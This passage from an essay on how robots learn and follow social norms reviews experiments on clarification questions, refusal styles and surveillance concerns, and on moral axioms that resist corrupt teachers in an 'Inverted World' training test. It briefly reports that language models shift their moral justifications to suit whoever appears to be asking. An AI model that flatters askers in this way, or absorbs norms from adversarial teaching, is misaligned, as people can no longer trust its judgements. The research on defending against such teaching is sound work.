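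Even with colleagues' approval, she is still nearly five times as likely to be an ordinary offender. The critics accept that it is usually safer to treat an apparent violation as a violation. But a robot that does this will always be late when a norm does change, and in the meantime it may make the old norm look more secure than it is.

### How quickly to update

A robot can avoid judging individuals by tracking how many people comply. Imagine that it estimates compliance with a norm once a week and moves its estimate a fixed fraction *a* of the way towards what it has just observed:

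new estimate = old estimate + a × (observed compliance − old estimate)

Compliance has been steady at 90 per cent and suddenly falls to 20 per cent. After *n* weeks the robot's estimate is

20 + 70 × (1 − a)ⁿ

If the robot stops following the norm once its estimate falls below 50 per cent, its behaviour depends heavily on *a*.

| Fraction *a* | Weeks until the estimate falls below 50% | Estimate after a two-week lapse |
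|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 37.5% |

With *a* at 0.05, the robot keeps following a norm for about four months after the norm has ended. At 0.5 it reacts in two weeks, but it also reacts to a two-week lapse, perhaps one that happened because half the staff were ill and the rest were rushed. The middle setting copes with a two-week lapse and detects a lasting change within a month, but a four-week lapse would mislead it. No value of *a* avoids this problem, because during a lapse the robot's records are identical to those it would have if the norm had ended.

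A norm can lapse for a long time and then return, as the handshake did after the pandemic. A robot with any of these three settings would probably have recorded that the norm had ended, when people had only suspended it.

Whether it is worse for a robot to drop a norm too late or too soon depends on the norm. In an epidemic, a robot that offers its hand for 17 weeks too long is dangerous, while one that stops too soon only seems cold. The opposite is true of knocking on patients' doors, because a robot that stops too soon will walk in on people who are undressing. A designer should therefore decide separately how quickly the robot updates each norm. That requires knowing what the norm protects, which Malle's tuple does not record.

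### Retraining as a reply

The critics suggest continuously training the robot on new material that reflects a society's current norms. This would help with stories from 2017, but it does not solve the problem of speed. If a model has learned from a million sentences and receives 10,000 new ones each month, the new ones make up only 11 per cent of the total after a year. An engineer can give them more weight, but choosing that weight is the same decision as choosing *a*. Writers also tend to describe a change in manners after it has happened.

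Retraining can also teach a robot changes for the worse. Suppose hand-washing compliance on a ward falls from 90 to 20 per cent because the nurses have too many patients. A robot that tracked only behaviour would treat the norm as expired. If it recorded prevalence and deontic force separately, as Malle and colleagues propose, it could detect that staff still wanted everyone to wash their hands and keep treating the norm as firm.

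A quick estimate is more useful for deciding when to ask than for deciding how to act. A robot with *a* at 0.5 could notice after two weeks that few people were knocking, keep knocking itself, and ask staff and patients whether they still wanted it to. If the staff had just been busy, they would say so. The robot would detect changes as early as the fastest robot in the table, but it would occasionally ask an unnecessary question.

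All these methods treat the robot as an observer of norms that change independently of it. But people also observe the robot, and if its behaviour changes what they think is acceptable, it will later learn norms that it helped to create. Retraining could strengthen this effect.

### A question that makes a wrong seem permissible

The best evidence that a robot can alter people's moral judgements comes from clarifying questions, which seem harmless. If someone asks a robot for the mug and there are two, for example, the robot asks which one. Many robots ask such a question as soon as their software finds an ambiguous phrase, before any moral reasoning program has checked the request. A robot told to punch a student may therefore ask whether the speaker means Alice or Bob, even if its rules would never let it punch anyone.

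People normally ask for details only when the answer affects what they will do next, so a listener can reasonably infer from the robot's question that it would punch one of the two. If the speaker chooses Alice and the robot then refuses to punch her, Bob still has reason to worry.

In *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018) tested whether such a question also changes what people themselves consider permissible. They asked 47 Americans on Mechanical Turk to imagine a robot with rudimentary ethical training in front of two computers, both important pieces of laboratory equipment. The participants answered three questions on scales from 1 to 7. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask whether they meant the left one or the right one, and answered the same questions again.

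| Question | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be permissible for the robot to destroy one? | 2.38 | 3.83 |
| Would the robot think it permissible? | 3.13 | 4.62 |
| Would the robot obey the order? | 4.15 | 5.17 |

The participants' own judgement rose by almost a point and a half, from fairly clear disapproval to near the middle of the scale. The Bayes factor for this change was 1,069, which means the data were 1,069 times as likely if there was a rise as if there was none. Statisticians commonly regard a Bayes factor above 100 as extreme evidence.

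The rise was real, but the robot's question may not have caused all of it. Participants imagined giving the order themselves, and people seldom picture themselves ordering the destruction of useful equipment for no reason, so some may have assumed the computers were due for scrapping. They would then have changed their minds about the situation but not about the norm against wrecking other people's property. The study also had no control group, so answering the questions twice could have had some effect.

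In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) dealt with part of this by using videos and a control group. Participants watched the humanoid robot Pepper tell a man that a colleague's experiment had been running all night on one of two computers. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers. They then watched one of two further videos, assigned at random, in which the man asked Pepper either to inspect the computer or to knock it over. In both videos, Pepper asked whether he meant the one on the left or the one on the right, and participants gave their ratings again.

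Jackson and Williams report that the earlier results held. The robot's question about knocking over a computer gave participants a false impression of its intentions and weakened their own sense that the act was wrong. The control group rules out repeated questioning and ordinary requests for clarification as explanations. However, the man's orders also differed between the two videos, and hearing a person calmly ask a robot to knock over a computer could make the act seem more acceptable whatever the robot said.

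### Checking before asking

To remove the problem, the robot must consider whether it would do a thing before asking which thing is meant. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, built this into DIARC, a software architecture for robots. When an order is ambiguous, the program lists its possible meanings and simulates each in a copy of the robot's model of the world. It sets aside any that would require a forbidden or impossible action and records why. What the robot says depends on how many meanings are left:

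- **None.** It explains why it cannot do any of them.
- **One.** It assumes that the speaker meant this one, says so, and begins.
- **Several.** It asks which of these the speaker meant and does not offer the others.

If there are two vases, one plastic and one too fragile to touch, and someone tells the robot to get "the vase", the robot says it assumes the speaker wants the plastic one and goes to get it. If there are two notebooks and someone tells it to destroy "the notebook", it replies that it cannot destroy either because destroying things is forbidden.

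Jackson and Williams tested the program's replies by showing 80 people one video each. In the video, a man arrives at an empty office, decides he deserves a bonus for being the only one at work, and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it cannot steal either because stealing is forbidden.

People who heard the refusal considered the theft less permissible than people who heard the question, with a Bayes factor of 18.7. There was much stronger evidence that they thought the robot itself would disapprove of the theft (Bayes factor 12,924) and considered its reply appropriate (7,691). They also rated the robot as more intelligent (798).

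Unlike the previous experiment, this one keeps the man's request the same in both versions and changes only the robot's reply. It cannot show whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal strengthened it, because nobody rated the theft without hearing a reply. Jackson and Williams likewise conclude only that their method reinforced the norm or at least avoided weakening it. Together, the two video experiments are good evidence that a robot's words can change how people judge an act. But participants rated one act in one place straight after a short video, and none of these experiments tested whether people behaved differently a week later.

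Jackson and Williams expect robots to have this influence because people see them as social and moral agents, somewhat like members of the community. But not everyone sees robots this way. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, told 370 people about a robot that advised a repairman on whether to divert a runaway train. When asked how much blame the robot deserved for its advice, 38.9 per cent rejected the idea that a robot could meaningfully be blamed. A machine can still influence people who refuse to blame it, as a road sign does, but researchers should check whether it shifts their judgements as much as other people's.

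The repair also depends on the robot's list of forbidden actions. If firm refusals strengthen norms, they will strengthen outdated and unfair ones too. If a robot refused to correct doctors and told every new nurse that correcting them is forbidden, it would teach that norm as effectively as Pepper teaches people not to steal.

### How a robot should say no

Even a justified refusal can be too harsh or too mild, and Wen and Williams cite research in which people thought less of robots that misjudged how harsh to be. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues studied how a robot should word its objections. They showed 200 online participants, nearly all in North America, short videos about a robot working with two people, Riley and Sam. When Sam leaves the room, Riley asks the robot to do something wrong. Participants rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Tampering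 with the codes for collecting payment averaged 6.5, cheating on the task and bullying Sam about 5.2 each, and playing a prank on Sam 3.6.

The robot refused in one of four styles. It was blunt, apologized formally and appealed to the rules, spoke informally as if to a friend, or only hinted that something was wrong. Each participant saw every style once and every request once.

| Style of refusal | Likely to be effective | Appropriate | Fits the offence (4 = about right, lower = too polite) |
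|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.17 | 5.76 | 3.75 |
| Formal and apologetic | 5.13 | 6.14 | 2.90 |
| Friendly and informal | 4.63 | 5.24 | 3.39 |
| Hinting | 4.05 | 5.14 | 3.35 |

Participants thought that the two direct styles would work better and were more appropriate. An earlier laboratory experiment with only 31 engineering students had the same result. This gives designers a reason not to have robots copy the indirect ways people often soften criticism. One participant complained that some of the robot's replies were not even a yes or a no.

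Mott and colleagues recommend that robots stay direct but vary their harshness, with blunt refusals for violations that have material consequences and formal ones for those that hurt people's feelings. Their data support directness better than they support varying the harshness. They had predicted that matching the style to the seriousness of the request would make replies seem more proportionate, but found strong evidence against this. People also found the formal style the most appropriate of the four, even though they judged it the most over-polite for the offence. A designer could therefore defend using the formal style throughout.

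A robot must also decide which reasons to give when it has more than one. For *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues showed 97 Americans videos in which someone orders a small robot called Nao to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabbie, who is asleep. The cup is empty or holds water or hot coffee. Participants knew beforehand that pushing was fairly hard for the robot and throwing was nearly impossible. Each saw three of the nine orders and chose the best of four replies to each, making 291 choices in all.

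| Reason the robot gives for refusing | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| None ("I cannot do that") | 20 |

In 89 per cent of cases, people chose a reply that called the act wrong. They did so about as often for an empty cup as for hot coffee. A robot that refuses to throw coffee at Gabbie only because it would miss seems willing to throw it if its aim improves. Asking which computer to knock over has the same unwanted implication. People were almost evenly divided on whether the robot should also mention its poor aim. Some thought it weakened the moral point, and others thought it would discourage the person from asking again.

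The participants in both studies judged replies addressed to somebody else. Their ratings show which replies onlookers prefer, but not whether Riley would have given up on the idea or waited until the robot had left.

### Robots that police norms

A robot that can object to wrongdoing can also monitor people. Mott and colleagues asked participants what else they would want to know before judging the robot in a real workplace. The question didn't mention privacy, but about 20 participants raised the collection or sharing of data, and one asked whether the robot reported bad behaviour to anyone else. Another 17 worried about the robot enforcing its designers' norms, and 16 about the power an organisation might give it over staff.

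These numbers are small, but the answers reveal a problem that better wording cannot solve. A reproach from a machine that keeps records for the manager is closer to a disciplinary warning than the same sentence from a colleague. Mott and colleagues conclude that the risks of building robots that respond to violations may sometimes outweigh the benefits, because such robots must perceive, remember and assess what people do. They worry especially about companion robots for adolescents, who might talk about their mental health or sexuality without realising who else could find out.

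Wen and Williams want robots to have a good moral influence on people, but they raise the same concern, which they call "norm policing". They warn against turning robots into surveillance machines or into tools that law enforcement and other parts of an oppressive state could misuse. They also see a danger in the idea that embarrassment can improve people, because a robot that gave this benefit too much weight might look for chances to shame people in public.

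Designers could avoid much of this by treating refusals and rebukes differently. A robot that refuses an order needs to understand only what someone has said to it and can delete the conversation afterwards, but a robot that rebukes people for how they treat one another has to watch everybody all the time. A hospital could let its robot refuse anything improper but speak up about other people's conduct only when someone is in danger.

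This limit would also protect norm entrepreneurs. A robot can seldom tell them from offenders, so one that rebuked every violation would rebuke the first clerk to come to work without a tie and the first nurse to question a doctor. If it followed the norm itself but said nothing to people who broke it, a mistake about the norm's future would harm them much less.

### Care, sex robots and voice assistants

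The critics argue more broadly that norm-compliant robots will almost certainly help create new norms, some worse than the ones they replace. These broader claims about how robots change norms rest on much less evidence than the findings from the experiments with Pepper.

Their evidence about voice assistants comes closest to a measurement. Some researchers report that long-term users may come to sound abrupt, because the software handles direct commands best and encourages them to leave out polite phrases. In a 2019 YouGov survey, more than half of users said they were rude to their assistants. That shows how people speak to machines, but many of them may still say "please" to their families. To find out whether the habit spreads, researchers could give assistants to some households at random and, some months later, compare how people in households with and without them make requests of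 one another.

The argument about sex robots has more steps and less support. The philosopher John Danaher and others suggest that a robot that never objects may represent a bad norm of sexual conduct. The critics add that a user who took it for a realistic partner might then ignore the norms of consent with people. Users would have to mistake the robot's compliance for a model of human sex, and keep believing it even after being with real partners who object. The critics cite no experiment on either step. The possible harm is serious enough to justify research, and a designer can decide against a robot that accepts anything without waiting for the results.

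Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, argues that using companion robots devalues care by equating the attention of an unfeeling machine with that of someone who cares what happens to the patient. Lonely people may learn to accept the machine's attention as good enough. Whether this devalues care is partly a question of value, which experiments can't settle. But researchers could find out whether families visit less often once a relative has a robot, or whether patients start to expect less of the nurses.

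The critics' most convincing example is a nurse-like robot that has perfect bedside manners but cannot adjust a dose of painkillers or handle an emergency. Patients would have to remember to call a human nurse for these things, and nurses would have to avoid leaving patients alone with the robot for too long. Some new norms of this kind are almost unavoidable, because they follow from what the robot cannot do. The robot's good manners may even make these norms harder to remember, because patients could easily forget the limits of something that talks like a nurse. It is unclear whether the ward would be worse off, but the hospital could partly find out by comparing the time the robot saves nurses with the time they spend reminding patients what it cannot do.

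## Whether following norms is enough to act well

A robot on a hospital ward could learn exactly what the people there demand of one another, keep up with every change, and still do wrong. If the staff insist that nobody corrects a doctor, a robot that follows this norm will say nothing when it sees a doctor draw up ten times the right dose. Its record of the norm is accurate, but it is a mistake to treat that record as an instruction.

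### From what people demand to what is right

The robot's reasoning has two steps:

1. The people on this ward demand that nobody corrects a doctor.
2. Therefore the robot ought not to correct a doctor.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premise only describes what some people want. The philosopher David Hume drew attention to this gap between "is" and "ought" in the eighteenth century. An engineer can make the argument valid by adding the premise that a robot ought to do whatever the people around it demand. But nobody could learn that premise by watching the ward, and anyone who doubts that compliance amounts to good behaviour will doubt the premise too.

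The premise that a robot ought to do whatever the people around it demand also produces contradictions. A patient's family may expect to hear a grave diagnosis before she does, while the hospital staff expect her to hear it first. According to the premise, the robot ought both to tell the patient first and to tell her family first. An engineer could program it to follow only the hospital's norms, but that choice needs a reason, and the staff's demand isn't enough, because the family makes a demand too.

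A weaker and more plausible premise is that a robot should normally do what people demand, because most of their demands protect someone. But this gives the robot no reason to follow a norm that protects nobody, such as one against reporting an overdose.

Robotics researchers distinguish "is" from "ought" in a way that is easy to confuse with Hume's distinction. Olson and Forbus cite Hume to explain why their first program stored what people do separately from what they demand. But the program learned both from its teachers, and neither entry records whether the teachers are right.

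### Moral rules and conventions

A designer might hope to let the robot learn conventions from the people around it while protecting moral rules from their influence. That requires a way to tell the two apart, and psychologists have studied whether people do so themselves. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, sets out the questionnaire they commonly used. A researcher describes a transgression, such as killing someone or a boy going into the girls' bathroom, and asks:

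- Is it OK to do this?
- How bad is it?
- Why is it bad?
- If an authority said it was OK, would it then be OK?
- Would it be OK in another place or at another time?

The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued in 1983 that people distinguish moral transgressions from conventional ones. They regard moral transgressions as more serious, and as wrong more generally and whatever an authority says, and they give different kinds of reasons for condemning each. A child who says that a teacher could give boys permission to use the girls' bathroom, but could not make it all right to hit people, is drawing this distinction. Lawrence Kohlberg had placed the ability to draw it late in development, after a stage at which people judge by their feelings and another at which they judge by the opinions of others. Turiel and others argued that even young children have it.

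Other researchers doubt that the mind separates moral judgement so clearly from other judgements of conduct. According to *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), Jonathan Haidt's intuitionist account and Sripada and Stich's work on the psychology of norms treat moral judgement as one form of a broader capacity for judging conduct. If they are right, people may have no special faculty for telling moral norms from other norms, so a designer cannot simply copy the boundary from human psychology.

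Beliefs about harm also complicate the boundary between morality and custom. The anthropologist Richard Shweder described Brahmans who think that eating chicken after a funeral is wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. An outsider with different beliefs about souls would probably call this a dietary custom, but the Brahmans give the same kind of reason that people give for not hitting a child.

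Even if psychologists agreed on the distinction, it would only describe how people think. It could show that a community treats a rule as binding whatever anyone in authority says, but the rule could still be bad. The questionnaire is still useful to a hospital that is collecting norms. If staff say that the head nurse could allow a third visitor but could not allow anyone to mock a patient, the designer learns something that prevalence and deontic force don't capture, and could let the robot relax the rule about visitors but not the one about mockery.

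### Luck in one's teachers

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", and had also said it loved feminism. Microsoft took it down the same day.

Olson concludes from this that any machine that gets all its moral beliefs from its teachers will believe whatever they teach. If they say that hitting people is wrong, it acquires a true belief, but other teachers could just as easily have taught it the opposite. Philosophers call this epistemic luck, as when someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

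Olson exempts conventions from the argument. Nobody could work out from first principles that people should wear suits to meetings, so a robot that learns this from its colleagues isn't right merely by luck. He accepts that some conventions become morally important, such as driving on the right once other people's safety depends on it.

His remedy is to give the robot moral guard rails, a small set of basic principles that no later teaching can override. When someone teaches the robot a norm, it tries to connect the norm to one of these principles. So if an internet troll says that people should hate Jews, the robot can take this as evidence of what some group believes and still refuse to adopt the belief.

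Olson also proposes a test in which researchers train a machine on correct judgements, train it again on the same judgements reversed, and then question it. The machine should change its views on conventions but keep its moral views. He does not think careful initial training would be enough, because later examples could override it. A person might need several lifetimes to go through millions of corrupt examples, but a machine could do so easily.

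This kind of luck affects people too, since children raised by cruel adults may learn to be cruel. A robot's good conduct still has value when it depends on luck, because patients benefit from gentle treatment wherever the robot's habits came from. But the argument does show that this good conduct is fragile, which matters to a hospital that cannot choose everyone who will talk to its robot.

A defender of learning could answer that language models depend much less on any one teacher, because they learn from enormous amounts of text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that such models can form moral abstractions without explicit moral teaching. But it also reviews evidence that their verdicts on particular cases can conflict with the principles they state, and that their moral justifications can change to suit whoever appears to be asking.

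*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) studied openly available models with linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's internal activity. It used one probe for each of six moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty. The six probes overlapped but did not merge into a single detector of moral content. Their arrangement appeared to reflect the statistics of the training text rather than a division that moral psychologists had predicted, although the test of that division was weak. So a model that learns from everyone's writing may avoid the influence of a bad teacher but still depend on what people happen to have written.

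### Five axioms in an inverted world

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built and tested a version of the guard rails by adding five axioms to their program for learning norms. Four forbid harming an agent, hindering someone's freedom, hindering access to resources, and acting unfairly. The fifth requires helping others.

Their worked example concerns kicking a dog. Suppose a teacher tells the program that this is permitted. Without axioms, the program's only evidence is the teacher's statement. If it gives the statement the weight that the earlier version did, it assigns 0.9 of its belief to "optional" and leaves 0.1 unassigned. The 2023 program accepts a judgement if the average of two figures is at least 0.9. One is the belief that directly supports the judgement, here 0.9, and the other is all the belief that does not contradict it,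 here 1. The average is 0.95, so the program would accept that kicking a dog is permitted after a single statement.

With the axiom against harm, the program checks the act before it adopts the teacher's view:

1. It sets up an imaginary scene in which someone kicks a dog.
2. It finds in its store of general knowledge that a dog is a kind of agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming one.
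3. It concludes that the scene contains a forbidden act, and classes "kicking a dog is impermissible" as knowledge.
4. Since knowledge takes priority over belief, it rejects the teacher's view, however often the teacher repeats it.

The second step depends on facts. If nobody had told the program that dogs are agents, the axiom would not have applied and the teacher would have succeeded. A corrupt teacher could therefore leave the axiom alone and mislead the program about the facts, for instance by persuading it that dogs feel nothing. People who want to justify cruelty often argue this way.

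In their main experiment, Olson and Forbus took 133 descriptions of transgressions from earlier psychological studies and reversed the judgements. In this "Inverted World", people must hit each other, eat with their fingers and talk back to their teachers. Olson and Forbus trained the program on these judgements, with and without the axioms, and tested it on the 109 descriptions that were not duplicates. A good program would learn the local table manners but would not learn that hitting is obligatory.

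| Type of norm | Number tested | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibition | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Moral obligation | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Convention | 75 | 75 | 74 |

The zeros are expected, because a program that accepts whatever it is told must fail when everything it is told about morality is false. The axioms covered every prohibition and blocked only one convention, which is more informative.

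The program did badly with obligations because they don't carry over from general acts to specific ones, as prohibitions do. Hitting is a way of harming, so if harming is forbidden, hitting is too. Sharing food is a way of helping, so an obligation to share implies an obligation to help, but an obligation to help doesn't imply an obligation to share, since one could help in some other way. The program therefore could not refute a teacher's claim that one should not help an injured person. Olson and Forbus suggest making the obligations more specific or having the program consider what happens to people when nobody helps them.

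The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the axioms are correct. When the earlier studies disagreed about whether a transgression was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus changed the label to fit their axioms. They also added concepts by hand when the program's knowledge base lacked one that an axiom needed. The score therefore measures how well the program applies the five axioms to cases its designers had already sorted by those axioms. A Brahman who sorted them might have marked some answers differently. Olson and Forbus would say he was mistaken, since they hold that some acts are wrong whatever a society believes.

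The axioms blocked only one convention, that people should talk back to their teachers, because the program's knowledge base linked talking back to harm. If a hospital robot's knowledge base similarly linked contradicting a doctor to harming him, the robot would protect the norm of silence as firmly as a moral principle.

Olson and Forbus discuss a further problem, which arises in medicine. A surgeon is obliged to cure her patient and has to cut him to do it. Cutting is a form of harm, so the program would conclude that harm is both obligatory and forbidden. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because they reveal moral dilemmas, which a later program might resolve by comparing degrees of harm. Until then, a nurse robot with these axioms would treat even a routine injection as a dilemma.

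### Ethics beyond codes and imitation

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, think that both learning from others and programming in principles misunderstand ethics. Their example of learning is the Moral Machine, which collected 40 million responses about whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. They compare this approach to having a program learn chess by copying grandmasters. The program can do this without a definition of winning, but someone has to know which players are good.

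Choosing whose moral views to copy takes moral judgement. Researchers who survey people about dilemmas would presumably not want a sample of sadists, and to avoid one they must be able to recognise cruelty before they see the results. Engineers likewise say that an algorithm must avoid bias even if most of the people surveyed are biased, so they are judging the majority by a standard that did not come from it.

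The point about bias is the stronger of the two. If 2 people in 100 are sadists, including them in the survey will hardly ever change the majority's answer. Researchers could also exclude them simply for being unusual, without making any moral judgement. The difficulty is serious only when cruelty is common, and then researchers cannot tell from the survey that it is cruelty.

Génova and colleagues add that parents would be outraged if a government told schools to teach children to imitate the majority. They see critical thinking as the beginning of ethics. The norm learning that Malle and his co-authors describe is not designed to teach robots critical thinking, although their training game might encourage the human teachers to think critically.

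They think codes are no better. They argue that to obey the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, the robot must recognise who deserves protection, foresee the consequences of its actions, and judge which consequences are bad. The same three difficulties apply to the axiom against harming an agent. Olson and Forbus's program could protect the dog only because its knowledge base already classed dogs as agents, and it cannot determine whether the benefit of an injection justifies the pain.

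Génova and colleagues conclude that an ethical life involves wanting to be a good person and responding to each individual as unique, which no set of rules achieves. But they accept that robots may learn to do the right thing, and say it is important that they do. Their deepest objection is therefore to calling a robot good. A patient can reasonably care more about whether a robot brings her the right tablets, and codes and imitation may both help with that, provided someone with critical judgement oversees them.

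### Grasping what a norm is for

In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) look for a position between rigid rules and imitation. They argue that a competent person follows the spirit of a norm, meaning what matters most about it and guides how people apply it when circumstances change. A driver who stops at red lights will go through one if it is broken or a police officer waves her on. Shoppers who kept queuing to pay during a fire alarm would be oblivious to the situation rather than properly following the norm.

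A robot can also obey the letter of a norm and defeat its purpose. In Pittsburgh in 2019, a delivery robot stopped at the edge of a crossing, on the dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needed to get off the road. Waiting at the kerb is normally correct, but the norm exists so that people can move about safely, and here the robot blocked someone who had no other path.

This kind of failure is hard to correct through approval and disapproval. People punish violations, but they tend to roll their eyes at pointless obedience. Arnold and Scheutz describe a customer who takes twelve enormous cases of bottles to a checkout for "12 items or less". He has broken no rule, so a robot that learned only from reprimands would learn little from such a case.

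They also imagine a distracted pedestrian in the path of a truck. A robot that has learned by watching people has rarely if ever seen one person push another in such a place, so it has no reason to push him clear. The five axioms might not help either. If the robot's knowledge base classed a hard shove as harm, the axioms would prohibit the shove, and the obligation to help would not cover it. A robot that understood why people shouldn't push each other would see that the reason does not apply here.

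Arnold and Scheutz propose that a robot learn in four steps:

1. It learns which features of its surroundings make up a social context, such as being asked for directions.
2. It learns explicit norms for that context, including the reasons for exceptions. A person normally gives directions if she knows the way, but not to a robber who is escaping.
3. Where the norms conflict, it learns which consistent set of them to follow.
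4. It learns which of the actions those norms allow will best achieve its goals.

At the time, they thought engineers knew how to do only the last of these. They doubted that training on human preferences would solve the rest, because nobody could say whether learning "wait for your turn" would take a hundred examples or many more than a thousand. Later language models can often explain what such a norm is for, which helps with the second step. But the planners Zhao and colleagues tested show that a model may still fail to act on a norm.

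If a robot accepts reasons for suspending a norm, people will also give it bad ones. Arnold and Scheutz cite the sociologists Sykes and Matza, who listed five ways delinquents excuse themselves, such as claiming that nobody got hurt or that they were serving a higher loyalty. A visitor might tell the robot that the rule about medical notes is meant for strangers and that he is the patient's brother. Arnold and Scheutz suggest limiting the kinds of reasons a robot will consider. A shop robot could respond to a spill or a fire but should not join an argument about medical protocols.

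Knowing what a norm is for doesn't establish whether its purpose is good. If the rule against correcting doctors exists to prevent confusion in an emergency, a robot that understood this would speak up about an overdose when there was time. But if the rule exists to protect the doctors' standing, a robot that understood this would apply it more skilfully than one that knew only the words, and might also stop a nurse from hinting at the mistake.

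### Whether a community can correct itself

Defenders of norm learning can reply that communities have moral norms as well as manners, and that people use the moral ones to criticise the others. A hospital ward where nobody may correct a doctor probably also has a norm against letting patients come to harm. A robot that learned both would have grounds to object to the norm of silence without being given a moral axiom from outside the community.

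Much moral criticism among people works this way. Answering critics of norm-compliant robots, Arnold and Scheutz similarly observe that people who want to change a practice can, and sometimes must, rely on norms to do it. But a robot that settles conflicts between norms by their deontic force will still keep quiet if the staff demand deference more strongly than the reporting of mistakes. Internal criticism can succeed only if somebody decides that a norm protecting patients comes first even when the staff insist on it less.

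Defenders can also reply that Olson is criticising a purely empirical learner, which they never proposed to build. In 2019 Malle and colleagues recommended a hybrid that begins with legal, moral and social norms and then learns more. They knew about Tay and warned that some people would try to corrupt a robot. They answered that children face the same danger, and that "we must trust human communities to make up for the failings of some teachers".

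The crucial difference from Olson's proposal is that their robot may update the norms it starts with. This is sensible for norms about greetings and dress, but if the robot can also update the norm against hurting patients, enough bad teaching could remove that protection. They do not say which initial norms, if any, later teaching should be unable to change.

How far a community can make up for a bad teacher depends partly on how the robot counts what it is told. Suppose ten members of staff each tell Olson and Forbus's earlier program once that it must not read patients' letters, and one visitor tells it eleven times that it may. The program treats a norm as settled once one side leads by a single statement, so the visitor's eleven statements would outweigh the staff's ten. If the program counted each speaker only once, the staff would win ten to one. That change would justify much of the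 trust that Malle and colleagues place in communities, but it would not help on a ward where the ten members of staff are wrong and the visitor is right.

### Who chooses the axioms

A fixed axiom protects the robot from corrupt teachers by giving its designers more authority than anyone else, but designers can be wrong too. Olson raises this objection himself. He compares the designers to a God whose commands settle what is right, and admits that "because the designers say so" is as much a fact about some people as "because the staff say so". He answers that the axioms should be abstract enough to depend little on any one society's outlook, but calls for more work on the objection. His doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), defines morality as a set of objective norms that may not exist in the minds or behaviour of any population. If they do not, no survey could reliably find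 them, and designers would have no guarantee of finding them either.

Abstract axioms are easier to agree on, but they postpone much of the disagreement. Nearly everyone accepts that it is wrong to harm people and wrong to hinder their freedom. When an old man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, these two principles conflict, and the axioms do not rank them.

Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner (2022), in *A Metaethical Reflection*, note that people disagree profoundly about what is right even within one culture. Some parents are strict and others lenient, for example, so there may be no single right way for a robot to teach a child to share. They raise but leave open the question of who should have the final authority to say which decision is more ethical, though they want people with disabilities and other under-represented groups to take part in design throughout. They think it is arguably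 justifiable to make robots follow formal laws or professional codes, but too early to release a robot that tries to reason about ethics as a person would.

Their own project shows how hard it is to avoid inferring "ought" from "is". They study whether a robot may deceive someone for her own good, for instance while playing a board game with a child or teaching an older adult to sort pills. To decide what the robot should do, they surveyed lay people and ethics experts about similar situations between humans. The experts' answers may be better reasoned, but the researchers still have to explain why the robot should follow anyone's answers.

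So axioms still depend on human judgement, but they make that judgement visible. A hospital's patients and staff could quickly read five principles and debate them, whereas nobody could review the thousands of remarks from which a robot had learned its habits. The hospital could also record who approved each principle and how to challenge it.

### Shared norms as a target for alignment

Some researchers respond to disagreement about principles by returning to norms. People who will never agree about ethics can still share a bus, and a machine might do well to aim at whatever makes that possible. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues for this aim because societies function despite deep disagreements that no argument will remove. It would replace the aim of alignment, which the paper says people usually understand as a match between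 one person's intentions and a machine's behaviour. The theory counts behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative. Sanctions include any words or actions that convey approval or disapproval.

*Reading the Room* (2026) also proposes aligning AI with norms that a community shares and enforces. It objects that common training methods set a fixed target in advance, although people's expectations change, and that even methods that represent many groups treat each group's values as static.

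These proposals can rest on the modest idea that living together peacefully is valuable and that shared norms make it possible, without assuming that whatever a group demands is right. This idea gives a robot a reason to respect norms it has no other reason to follow. But keeping the peace burdens some people more than others. A hospital ward where nurses are scolded whenever they question a doctor has a stable pattern of sanctions and perhaps very few arguments, but the arrangement harms the nurses and patients.

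Language models may also be poor at recognising which behaviour a community's norms cover. *Reading the Room* reports that they have a marked tendency to imitate behaviour that is not normative. Children often do this too, because when they cannot see why an adult does something, they infer that it must be a norm. A robot with the same tendency might see a nurse tap the drip stand twice before each injection and copy her, which would only look odd. It might also copy her if she habitually reused her gloves, even though nobody on the ward required it.
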